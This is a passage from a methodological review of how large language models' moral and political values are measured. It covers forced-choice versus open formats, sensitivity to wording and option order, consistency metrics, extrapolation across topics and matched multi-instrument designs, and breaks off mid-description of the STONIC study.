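Even with a coin flip added, the tester has decided which outcomes are possible. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, studied what happens when other actions are available. They assembled 307 two-option dilemmas, about half based on film plots and half on situations an AI system might face. They gave each dilemma a compromise, which keeps an important aim from each side, and a reframed option, which changes the terms of the conflict. Suppose an employee must either report a colleague for drinking at work or stay silent. A compromise might be to give the colleague a week to come forward, and a reframed option might be to bring in the company's doctor.

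Five people and 15 models judged each dilemma. The models saw the options in shuffled order under five different prompts. In the 164 dilemmas where people had written the two added options, human judges chose one of them 60.4 per cent of the time and models 41.0 per cent. In the other 143, where GPT-5 had written them, the human rate was similar, at 62.2 per cent, but the models' rate was 82.0 per cent. The models may prefer text in a style like their own, but the experiment can't establish this because the two groups contained different dilemmas.

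Either rate is high enough to limit what a binary test can predict. Choosing A over B shows that the model ranks A higher, but not that it would do A if it had other options. The extra options also changed which values the models' choices favoured. In the film dilemmas, the share of GPT-5's selected values that expressed freedom fell by 7.1 percentage points when the options were added, compared with 0.8 points for people. The extra options had the least effect on film dilemmas about safety and security, where people and models rarely chose an alternative.

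Choi and colleagues also asked models to write alternatives, and compared three models' proposals with those of people who had or were studying for graduate degrees. In head-to-head comparisons of compromises, the human proposals won 29.3 per cent of the time and each model's won 57 or 58 per cent. For reframed options, the human rate was 23.7 per cent and the models' rates ranged from 53.5 to 67.7 per cent. GPT-5's reframed options were about as feasible as the human ones, and Qwen 3.5's were less feasible. Because the prompts asked for an alternative, these results show that models can find a way out of a dilemma, but not how often they would suggest one unasked.

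### The case for forcing a choice

Researchers usually use forced choices to limit costs and make answers comparable. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) covers millions of responses and argues that longer free answers would have been impractical at that scale. This is a good reason for a very large experiment, but many studies are smaller. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) used a model to classify 146,350 free texts about issues in Sweden's 2026 election. The classifier assigned each text to one of five positions, including a neutral one, or marked it as a refusal. The researchers kept the refusals, which were only 0.9 per cent of the texts, as data.

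Defenders also point to agreement between tests. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* cites Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction on a variety of political questionnaires. But Rozado told the models to choose from a list, so this agreement doesn't rule out an effect of the format. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) keeps its questions comparable by taking them from the World Values Survey, and avoids forced choices by determining a model's position from its open-text answers.

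A stronger argument for forced choices is that they can expose a leaning that a politely balanced answer would hide. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) cites research on people in which forced-choice questionnaires reduced faking compared with rating scales. For models, it proposes a forced choice between options that sound equally desirable, so that the model can't just pick the more flattering one. The Political Compass lacks this safeguard because respondents agree or disagree with one statement at a time.

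Tam found some evidence of a hidden political leaning inside Llama 3.1. Tam used tweets by members of Congress to identify a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguished Republican from Democratic text. Preference training reduced the range of scores on this pattern more than fourfold but did not remove the pattern, and researchers could still produce more partisan text by amplifying it. A model can therefore give balanced answers and still have partisan structure inside it. A forced choice may not measure that structure, however, because the finished model's internal scores leaned slightly Republican, whereas forced-choice studies usually report a lean to the left.

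The best evidence for forced choices comes from Mahajan and colleagues, who ranked 16 values for each model in two ways, once from the abstract comparisons and once from 3,000 dilemmas in which the model had to pick an action. The two rankings matched much better when they allowed neutral answers in the abstract comparisons and counted only the decisive ones. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. The forced choices in the dilemmas evidently contained information about preferences that the model also expressed when it could stay neutral. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models because too few decisive choices remained.

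*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) provides weaker support. It compares ten models' priorities on an abstract questionnaire with their forced choices in concrete conflicts. On average, 7.8 of the ten models shifted in the same direction on a given value, compared with about 6.2 if the shifts were random and independent. The forced choices were therefore probably not arbitrary, although a bias in the dilemmas could also have pushed the models the same way.

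Some deployed systems have to choose, as when a moderation system either removes a post or leaves it up. A forced choice is the right format for testing these systems if the test cases resemble their real decisions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) shows why the resemblance matters. On 75 Swiss policy questions, 66 models agreed more with politicians on the left than with those on the right. But when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, this lean did not predict their votes. Two of them voted no on 83 to 94 per cent of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. Barmettler attributes this to an aversion to change.

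Dickerson and colleagues recommend that AI tools for ethically sensitive decisions have the option of handing a case over to a person, and that people be able to review the cases they hand over. A test of such a tool should offer the same option, because deciding when to use it is part of the tool's task.

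## Changing the wording, order or scale of the same question

Researchers can vary much more than the answer format. In a *perturbation experiment*, they test reliability by changing something that should not affect the answer and measuring how much the answer changes. For example, they might list "strongly disagree" first instead of last among the answers to the tax proposition.

Almost no measurement repeats perfectly, so researchers also need a point of comparison to judge whether a shift is large. Röttger and colleagues compared the effect of their ten paraphrases with the distance between two presidential candidates. Other teams have compared shifts with the differences between countries, people's own inconsistency, or the gaps between models. Studies that seem to disagree about whether models have stable values often use different points of comparison.

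### Shifts larger than the gaps between countries

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with four ordered answers, to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They presented the answers in both directions, so those for "How important is religion in your life?" ran either from "Very important" to "Not at all important" or the reverse. They also varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its full text.

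All five models gave significantly different answers when only the layout changed. To judge the size of these shifts, Khan and colleagues put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the standard deviation of people's answers between 15 countries. It was 0.114, and the models' shifts were often larger. A researcher who concludes from such a survey that a model is closer to German than to Japanese opinion might therefore reach a different conclusion if the answer options were listed in reverse order.

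This yardstick is fairly easy to exceed. On a four-point scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring answers are 0.33 apart, so answering one step higher on about a third of the questions raises the average by 0.114. National averages are close together because averaging hides large disagreements within each country. The result is strong evidence against matching models to countries, but weaker evidence against a broad claim, such as that a model treats religion as unimportant.

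The same team also tested preferences indirectly, using cover letters for technology jobs. GPT-4o rewrote each letter in two versions with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The five models then rated 600 pairs, 100 for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The researchers varied the number of points on the rating scale, the model's role, whether the model compared the two letters or rated them separately, and whether it had to give two or three sentences of reasoning.

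The number of points on the rating scale mattered least, with effects on the normalised ratings of 0.031 to 0.088. Asking for reasons had the largest effect, shifting the preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.770, but it shifted the preference on power distance by only 0.015. Fourteen of the 24 effects were statistically significant.

Some of these changes also alter the task. A job applicant and a hiring manager can reasonably want different things from a letter. The hiring manager's prompt also included the phrase "an organization focused on improvement and progress", which could favour letters with a long-term outlook. Long-term orientation showed the largest effect of role (0.367). Similarly, a model that gives reasons may take into account information it would otherwise have missed. The survey experiment is clearer evidence of instability because reversing a list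 adds no information.

### People are inconsistent too

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion by comparing models with individual people. They had GPT-4 write questions on topics it labelled controversial or uncontroversial in the United States, China, Germany and Japan. Including rewordings and translations, the set has about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. Two of the researchers checked the English rewordings and found that only three of the 657 on controversial topics changed the meaning.

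The team compared a model's answers across rewordings of one question, across related questions on one topic, across translations, and between multiple-choice and open answers. They used the probability that the model gave each option, which reveals shifts too small to change its top answer. Their measure builds on the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For distributions P and Q with the average M = (P + Q)/2, it is:

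JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × log(P/M) over all the options. To compare more than two wordings, the researchers found the distribution with the smallest average divergence from all of them, then averaged the divergences from that central distribution. With the two options "supports" and "opposes", the result runs from 0 to about 0.46. That maximum matches the formula if one uses natural logarithms and takes the square root at the end. A model scores the maximum if it gives one answer with 100 per cent probability in half the wordings and the opposite answer with 100 per cent probability in the other half. A model that moves from 90 to 60 per cent support scores about 0.13.

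For the human comparison, 84 people answered related questions on a topic and 81 others answered rewordings. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as these people, or more so. On related questions, average inconsistency was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3, although Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. Llama 3 was also more than twice as consistent across related questions on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones. For GPT-4o, the difference was only about 17 per cent. Models therefore tend to be least consistent on the contested questions that testers most want answered. Some of that variation is reasonable because, as Moore and colleagues note, someone can object to euthanasia morally without wanting to ban it.

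The human baseline covers only controversial US topics in English, and the measure treats people and models differently. The researchers could see only which option a person chose, so they counted that option as 100 per cent. Someone who switches from yes to no therefore gets the maximum inconsistency score of 0.46. A model that goes from 55 to 45 per cent "yes" also switches its top answer, but scores only about 0.04. Some of the models' apparent consistency may come from this difference in measurement.

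### Three ways to read an answer

The same issue may also explain Moore and colleagues' finding that models were generally more consistent before training on human judgements than after it. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) recorded both the models' probabilities and their top answers. Most models without this training changed their top answer more often than the trained versions, even though their probabilities moved less, because those probabilities were closer together and a small shift could put a different option on top. Which version counts as more stable therefore depends on whether the tester measures the probabilities or the top answer.

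Shen and colleagues put 206 questions from the World Values Survey to models from five families and compared three ways of scoring the answers:

- token scoring, which uses the probability that the reply starts with a label such as "A"
- sequence scoring, which uses the probability of the whole answer, such as "A. Strongly agree"
- text scoring, for which the model writes ten replies and the researchers count the options chosen

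They also compared three prompts. One gave a plain instruction, another began the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and a third included a worked example about animals. In separate comparisons, they reversed the order of the labels or replaced the letters with numbers. Top answers changed often under all three scoring methods, though less in larger models. Sequence scoring was the most stable overall. Averaging over the three prompts did not remove the effects of labels and order, and models that were sensitive to the prompt also tended to be sensitive to labels and order. Some models put more probability on "A" with a space before it than without one, and scoring the wrong version could change the top answer on more than half of the questions.

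Stable results alone are a poor reason to choose a scoring method. Shen and colleagues point out that a method that gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but meaningless.

### The order of the options

Khan and colleagues changed the layout, while Moore and colleagues mainly changed the words. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of change on the same questions. They tested models from four families on three sets of factual questions and three sets of opinion questions, including the Political Compass and the World Values Survey. They measured consistency as the share of a question's versions in which a model gave its most common answer to that question.

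| Change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Layout, such as spacing and capitals | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Labels of the options | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Rewording of the instruction | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Opinion questions were less stable overall, at 0.787 compared with 0.849, and the gap was widest for the order of the options. If the options of a four-option question rotate through every position, a model that always chose the same position would score 0.25, not far below the 0.33 in the table. But the table may overstate the effect of order, because Kamal and colleagues may have compared some opinion answers by position instead of content. They explain how they matched new labels to their original meanings, but for reordered options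 they mention only tracking the correct answer, which opinion questions don't have.

Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which an early Llama model chose option A 34.6 per cent of the time and D 15.8 per cent, on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the options. Most of this bias towards certain options came from the letters rather than the positions, so shuffling the options while keeping the letters in place doesn't necessarily remove it. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for order and labels in 43 models, the models' survey answers moved towards random choice.

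Option order can reverse a study's conclusion. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers trained models on different mixtures of opinion texts and measured how the models' agreement with survey statements changed. In most cases, reversing the order of the answer options reversed the direction of the change, so the same training mixture appeared to make a model more favourable to a value with one order and less favourable with the other.

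Some newer results are less worrying. *AuAu* (2026) tests models such as Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 for authoritarian leanings. Reversing the answers changed the average score by only 0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1, a difference that could be due to chance. However, an average across models can hide opposite shifts in individual models. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) also found that larger models had less order bias, but still some.

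To correct for order effects, testers ask each question in both orders and average the results. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), this is standard practice, and people's moral judgements also shift with order and wording. Didenko and colleagues cite evidence that alternating the order gives slightly more reliable results than asking the same number of times in one order. But averaging can make a model that always picks the first option look exactly neutral, as if it held a moderate view. Testers can detect this by also reporting how often the answer changes when they reverse the order.

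### When a new wording should change the answer

A model can also give stable answers because it misses a change in meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* by altering a few words in each of 30 moral scenarios, sometimes only one letter, to change the meaning. In one scenario, a person who cut off a village elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him".

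The researchers had 374 people rate either the original or the altered scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets. People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners and disapproved of one to free rightfully convicted prisoners, but GPT-4o-mini rated both campaigns above 3.8. Across all the scenarios, the average shift was 2.20 points for people and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. Centaur, a version of Llama trained on answers from psychology experiments, had the largest average shift of the four models, at 1.25.

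A test that counted only unchanged answers would have ranked GPT-4o-mini as the most stable of the four models. GPT-4o-mini may have treated the odd words as typing errors, although the prompt said they were not. All four models are old, so the numbers may not apply to current ones. The design is still useful because a good test should include both changes that should affect the answer and changes that should not.

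Reversing a statement should also change the answer. Someone who agrees that people should follow tradition ought to disagree that they should ignore it. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models and compared the results with human data. Among people, scores on original and reversed statements correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82, as expected. Among models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, so models that agreed more with the original statements also agreed more with the reversed ones. If all the items in a questionnaire were worded in the same direction, this tendency to agree would look like a consistent value.

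### Scores that move and rankings that mostly hold

Someone choosing between models may care more about which model scores higher than about the exact scores. Didenko and colleagues designed GYROval to test whether the ranking of models stays the same. Each of its 224 scenarios offers two defensible actions, one at each end of an axis adapted from the Inglehart–Welzel map, either sacred versus secular or obedient versus emancipative. A model's score is the share of its choices on the secular or emancipative side. The scenarios cover seven topics and four roles, in which the model gives advice, acts as an agent, chooses on someone's behalf, or judges another person's behaviour. The team tested twenty models in English, and eleven of them also in Russian and at a second temperature.

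They measured agreement between the rankings with *Kendall's W*. If n models are ranked under m conditions, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total, then, apart from a correction for ties:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if the order is identical every time, and averages 1/m if the rankings are random.

| What changed | Obedient–emancipative | Sacred–secular | Expected by chance |
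|---|---|---|---|
| Role (4) | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Topic (7) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Language (2) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Temperature (2) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

All the values are well above chance, but some rankings were more stable than others. For roles on the sacred–secular axis, a W of 0.51 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.35 between two rankings. Some of that disagreement is unavoidable because each role has only 28 scenarios per axis, and the researchers estimated that even perfectly stable models would reach a correlation of just 0.56. The top and bottom of the rankings were the most stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, while T-lite, a Russian model, moved from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis.

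The scores themselves varied much more. Across all models and both axes, they averaged 0.573 when the model acted as an agent and 0.797 when it judged someone else, a difference of more than 20 per cent of the scale. The range across topics was almost as wide, from 0.549 for science to 0.756 for family. The role also affected some models more than others. On the emancipative axis, DeepSeek v3.2's score varied by 0.071 across the four roles and GigaChat 2 Max's by 0.461. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the roles and topics used to produce it.

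Unlike an ordinary perturbation experiment, GYROval uses different scenarios for each role and topic, so the shifts in scores between roles or topics also reflect differences between the scenarios. Only the language and temperature comparisons use the same scenarios. Translation into Russian changed scores by an average of about 0.03 on one axis and 0.04 on the other.

The fixed order of the options is a more serious problem. An automated check identified the secular or emancipative option in 141 scenarios, and that option came second in 129 of them. A model that tended to pick the second option would score high and keep its high rank across roles, topics and languages, regardless of its values. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot study found no substantial order effect, but they no longer have its details and plan to repeat the test with both orders.

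### Why the studies reach different verdicts

Model size and age explain part of the disagreement, since larger and newer models often answered more consistently. But Khan and colleagues and Moore and colleagues both tested GPT-4o, so the choice of models can't explain all of it.

The two teams also made different changes, and Kamal and colleagues' results suggest that reordering options matters far more than rewording a question. This doesn't fully explain the difference in their results, because Moore and colleagues also tested for order bias and found it mainly in smaller models. The number of possible answers may explain the rest. Most of Moore and colleagues' questions had only an answer for and an answer against, so a model had to change sides to give a different answer. On Khan and colleagues' four-point scale, it could move from "rather important" to "very important".

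Both teams can be right because they use different standards of comparison. People's answers can vary a lot from one question to the next while the averages of two countries stay close together, because much of the individual variation cancels out in a large sample. Repeated runs don't cancel out a model's preference for a certain letter or position, so a model can be as consistent as an individual person and still give less dependable survey results than a national sample.

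The effect of wording also depends on the type of question. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested five prompt versions for each task. Scores on a form of the Portrait Values Questionnaire varied by 9.3 per cent of their average, compared with 2.5 per cent for decisions in concrete scenarios. These percentages are only roughly comparable because they come from different kinds of score, but they suggest that abstract self-descriptions are more sensitive to wording than choices between actions.

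GYROval can support comparisons between models without supporting claims about any one model's values, because a shift that all models share leaves their order unchanged. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) similarly found that when models judged the values expressed in other texts, rewording the prompt affected rankings of the texts less than absolute ratings.

GYROval used only one prompt template, so it is still unclear whether a ranking of models by their values would stay the same if the prompt were reworded. Evidence from general benchmarks is mixed. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Mizrahi and colleagues that measured how well model rankings agreed across prompt templates. Agreement (Kendall's W) fell below 0.55 on 10 of 25 tasks, and on 15 tasks at least one pair of paraphrases produced negatively correlated rankings. Didenko and colleagues also cite a study in which the ranking of models hardly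 depended on the template when results were averaged over the subjects of a knowledge test.

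## Whether results on some topics extend to others

People's opinions on different issues tend to be correlated. For example, someone who wants religion to play a bigger role in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Researchers rely on such correlations when they ask a model about a few issues and then call it liberal, or close to German culture. These labels also cover questions the researchers never asked, so they need evidence that the model's answers are correlated in a similar way.

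Results on some topics do not always extend to others. Khan and colleagues cite work by Santurkar and colleagues in which two early OpenAI models, liberal on most subjects, expressed conservative views on religion. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, cite a study by Ceron and colleagues in which most models favoured particular policies, but there was not enough evidence that they had a consistent ideology across policy areas. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) identifies the cultural domain of the questions as the dominant factor in how ten models behaved. Moore and colleagues found large models fairly consistent, but only across related questions on a single topic.

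### Grouping countries by some of their scores

Khan and colleagues tested extrapolation with Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, in five steps:

1. They selected the 65 countries with complete human scores on all six dimensions.
2. They divided the countries at random among five models. Each model answered Hofstede's 24-question survey 13 times, taking the perspective of a different country each time.
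3. They grouped countries with similar scores on all six dimensions, using a standard clustering algorithm called k-means. They did this once with the human scores and once with the models' scores.
4. They repeated the grouping with every smaller set of dimensions, from one dimension to five.
5. They measured how well each of these groupings matched the one based on all six.

The measure in the last step was the *adjusted Rand index*. The plain Rand index, R, is the share of country pairs that two groupings treat alike, by putting the two countries together in both or separating them in both. Random groupings also agree on many pairs, so the adjusted index (ARI) removes the agreement expected by chance:

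ARI = (R − expected R) / (1 − expected R)

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. If two groupings agree on 80 per cent of pairs and 68 per cent agreement would be expected by chance, the ARI is only 0.375.

The match rose from close to chance with few dimensions to above 0.8 with many. Someone who knew only how countries compare on individualism could therefore hardly tell which countries are similar overall.

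The human scores showed the same pattern, so it is not specific to models. It is also unsurprising, because Hofstede's dimensions describe different aspects of culture, and there is no reason to expect individualism to predict uncertainty avoidance well. However, including indulgence improved the match most for the human scores, while including uncertainty avoidance improved it most for the models.

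The high figures for large sets partly reflect shared data. A grouping based on five dimensions uses five sixths of the data behind the full grouping, so the match would rise as dimensions were added even if the six scores were unrelated random numbers. A stricter test would compare a grouping based on three dimensions with one based on the other three.

The design also limits what the result shows about any one model. The models were role-playing countries, which may reveal little about their default answers. Because each model covered different countries, a quirk of one model could also make its 13 countries look alike on every dimension. This may be why the models' groupings matched slightly better than the human ones. Even so, the experiment gives researchers who have tested two dimensions good reason to report a match on those two rather than a match with a culture.

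### Correct averages with the wrong relations

A more direct test of extrapolation is whether a model's answers to different questions are related as people's are. Suppose a survey contains one statement in favour of a bigger role for religion and another in favour of mothers staying at home. The invented figures below show how a population and two models might respond if each model answered the survey many times.

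| Response | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with both | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Disagrees with both | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Agrees only about religion | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Agrees only about mothers | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Correlation between the answers | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Both models agree with each statement half the time, just as people do, so a comparison that takes one question at a time would give both a perfect score. But in runs where it agrees with the statement about religion, model A also agrees with the one about mothers 80 per cent of the time, compared with only 20 per cent for model B. Using what we know about people to predict the second answer from the first therefore works for model A but fails badly for model B.

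Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, proposes a measure of this difference called *self-correlation distance*. The researcher calculates the correlation between every pair of questions, once across people and once across runs of the model, then combines the differences:

distance = √(sum of (model correlation − human correlation)²)

In the example, the difference is 0 for model A and 1.2 for model B. The distance depends on the number of questions, so it is only useful for comparisons within one study.

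Libovický put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small open models, treating each conversation as one respondent. When Mistral 7B gave reasons before its answers, its averages were very close to those of Americans. The mean squared difference was 0.022 on answers scaled from 0 to 1, within the range of 0.009 to 0.024 found between Western countries. But Mistral's self-correlation distance from Americans, which measures how differently answers to different questions correlate, was 1.62, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations. Llama 3 8B was further from the American averages (0.059), but its correlations were closer to those of Americans (1.29). Across all the set-ups, closer averages tended to go with less similar correlations between answers (a correlation of −0.39).

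One objection is that runs of a model are not people, and a developer who wants an assistant to behave consistently has no reason to want its runs to differ as citizens do. Each conversation also contained the whole questionnaire, so a model's earlier answers could have influenced later ones and strengthened the correlations. The measure matters most when researchers use a model to stand in for a population, which is the aim of distributional pluralism.

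Williams and colleagues compared groups, so they did not have to rely on variation between runs. They had a small model, Phi-3 Mini, answer 175 World Values Survey questions, all with ordered answers, as if it belonged to each of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They first described each group in the prompt, then used versions of the model trained further on Reddit posts from that group. If groups that value family highly also tend to respect authority, answers to those two questions are positively correlated, and the model's answers should show the same correlation.

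The trained versions came closer than the prompted model to the real spread of answers for eight of the ten groups. But their pattern of correlations between questions barely resembled the human one, with a similarity of 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the prompted model and 0.999 between two random halves of the human data. When the questions were combined into 12 broad topics, the similarity was −0.02 for the trained versions and 0.24 for the prompted model. Anyone who looked only at separate questions would have preferred the trained versions and would not have seen that they failed to reproduce the relations between topics. The experiment covers only one small model.

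Studies with many more models also suggest that models' answers are often too coherent. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and 68 questions about their work and attitudes to change. The best model scored 0.81 on a combined measure of how well its answers reproduced the human data, including the relations between questions. A simple statistical model fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82, and the real answers of the people in the profiles scored 0.89. A follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), found that the typical correlation between questions was 0.36 for language models and 0.22 for people. Most of these questions are not about values, but the same excess coherence in a value test would make a model look more principled than the people it is supposed to resemble.

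### The circle of values

Schwartz's circle of compatible and conflicting values predicts which answers go together. Rozen and colleagues used this prediction to check whether a model's answers in one conversation could plausibly come from one person. They compared the models with data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

Most models ranked the values much as people do, with correlations above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt. The main exception was GPT-4 with the basic prompt, which gave it no role. It ranked obeying rules first (16th among people) and caring for those close to you 18th (first among people).

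A good average ranking didn't guarantee a good structure. To measure structure, the researchers calculated the correlations between 19 values and drew a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together. They rotated and shifted the map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then added up the squared distances between matching points, so a perfect fit scores 0. The table gives the range of scores across six models and two temperatures.

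| The model answers as | Misfit with the human map |
|---|---|
| No one in particular (basic prompt) | 0.42–0.92 |
| Someone with a stated age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Someone with a particular name | 0.12–0.71 |
| A character it invented | 0.22–0.58 |
| Someone who holds a given value | 0.10–0.23 |

The basic prompt fit poorly partly because the answers varied so little. When a model gives almost the same answers every time, there is little variation from which to calculate a correlation, and in one case the calculation was impossible. This alone doesn't mean the model's values are incoherent. But the models also answered inconsistently when several items measured the same value, which is stronger evidence of incoherence.

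The last prompt worked best because the models adjusted their scores for other values to fit the one they were given. For example, a model told to answer as someone devoted to protecting nature would give high scores to neighbouring values on the circle and low scores to distant ones. Rozen and colleagues interpret this as an implicit understanding of how human values relate. That is a reasonable reading, but a model can understand how values relate without having them.

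The circular arrangement of values may come partly from language itself. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that numerical representations of survey items' text can recover dimensions of human values without any respondents. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found a similar arrangement inside a model, in activity patterns shared by the values it expresses by default and those it expresses when instructed. A tester can therefore extrapolate more safely when a model has an explicit role built around a value. The evidence for extrapolating is much weaker for an ordinary assistant with no role.

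### Repeatable rankings

Most of these tests let respondents rate every value highly. A *Q-sort* prevents this by making them rank a set of statements against each other. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each column held a fixed number of statements, with only eight in the top one. Twelve models ranked the same statements, ten times at each of two temperatures, and a program divided their rankings into the same columns.

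The human sorts fell into three broad viewpoints, which the researchers named empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. These viewpoints defined a structure showing which statements tend to be ranked higher or lower together. The researchers then derived a structure for each model from the differences between its repeated rankings. The table shows results for four of the models at temperature 0. A value of 1 in either column would mean perfect agreement.

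| Model | Agreement between repeats | Match with human structure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 1.000 | cannot be calculated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.997 | 0.065 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.599 | 0.371 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.372 |

The most repeatable models appear the least human-like, but the method makes this result likely. It derives a structure from differences in a model's answers, which are tiny if the model hardly varies and absent if it never does.

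In the same study, Zheng and colleagues made a simpler and more convincing comparison between each model's average ranking and the three human viewpoints, which doesn't require any variation between runs. The closest match was typically only 0.14, and no model exceeded 0.33 at either temperature. Even the models that gave the same ranking every time were therefore far from all three viewpoints.

A repeatable ranking is not necessarily valid, and it can also depend on how the tester words the request. When the researchers paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7.

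A model that matches people poorly could still have consistent priorities of its own. The human standard is also narrow. It rests on 35 people and an uneven set of statements, of which 42 concern justice and the welfare of all people and none has stimulation or humility as its main value. Still, the mismatch means that testers can't rely on the human pattern to predict a model's priorities. If a model ranks fairness highly, for example, it may not favour whatever else people who value fairness tend to favour.

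### When results do carry over

The best evidence that topics are connected in models comes from a training experiment. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to reproduce the spread of Americans' answers to survey questions on one of eight topics, then tested it on the others. The model's match with Americans' answers improved for all but one combination of training and test topics. It improved most when the two were related, such as when the model was trained on politics and tested on trust in institutions.

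Some of this gain may be unrelated to opinions. In a separate experiment, Jo reduced the average distance from human answers from 0.22 to 0.17 just by adjusting the temperature, which doesn't change the model's most likely answer. Full training reduced the distance to 0.13 on unseen questions. Part of what a model learns from one topic may therefore be that people disagree, which helps on every topic. The larger gains between related topics suggest that it also learns something about the opinions themselves, so it is more reasonable to extend a result from taxes to welfare than to religion, though a tester would still need to check a few welfare questions.

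Results can also extend across topics because models have answering habits that have little to do with the values being tested. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, emotions, values and well-being. A single dimension accounted for 47.1 per cent of the differences between models' questionnaire scores. Models at one end more readily agreed with statements about inner experience, such as feelings and bodily sensations, while those at the other end gave more socially desirable answers.

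This is only a partial explanation, because six properties of the statements, including these two, accounted for 22.1 per cent of the variation in how strongly each statement was linked to the dimension. But it suggests a second way to interpret any broad result. A model that scores high on benevolence, tolerance and concern for nature may give weight to the welfare of others across many topics, or it may agree with whatever sounds admirable. Testing more topics won't show which interpretation is right if every item is equally flattering. A tester would need items where the benevolent answer is the less attractive one.

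## Putting the same items through several instruments

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether language models have stable preferences, and it is hard to tell why. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences are coherent, and more so in larger models. Mikaelson and colleagues found coherent preferences in only 10.4 per cent of the model and topic combinations they tested, and none in 54.2 per cent. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, points out that the two teams used different models, questions and prompts, any of which could explain the disagreement. Didenko and colleagues describe a similar dispute about forced choices. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural effects grew stronger when models could answer freely, while Moore and colleagues found that models were fairly consistent between forced-choice and free answers.

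A *matched design* removes this ambiguity by giving the same models the same items through several instruments. Agreement between instruments still needs careful interpretation, because two with almost the same format may agree only for that reason. Two large studies from August 2026 used matched designs, one to study values and the other to study models' preferences about their own treatment.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

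Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, gave 5,144 situations from four existing banks of dilemmas to 35 configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A configuration is a model with fixed settings. Each situation came with two ready-made responses, or five in one of the banks, and the models dealt with it in three ways:

- rating: the model saw one response at a time and said how similar it was to its own thoughts, in six steps from "not like me at all" to "very much like me"
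- choice: the model saw two responses and picked the one closer to what it would do, once in each order
- free answer: the model saw no responses and wrote what should be done and why

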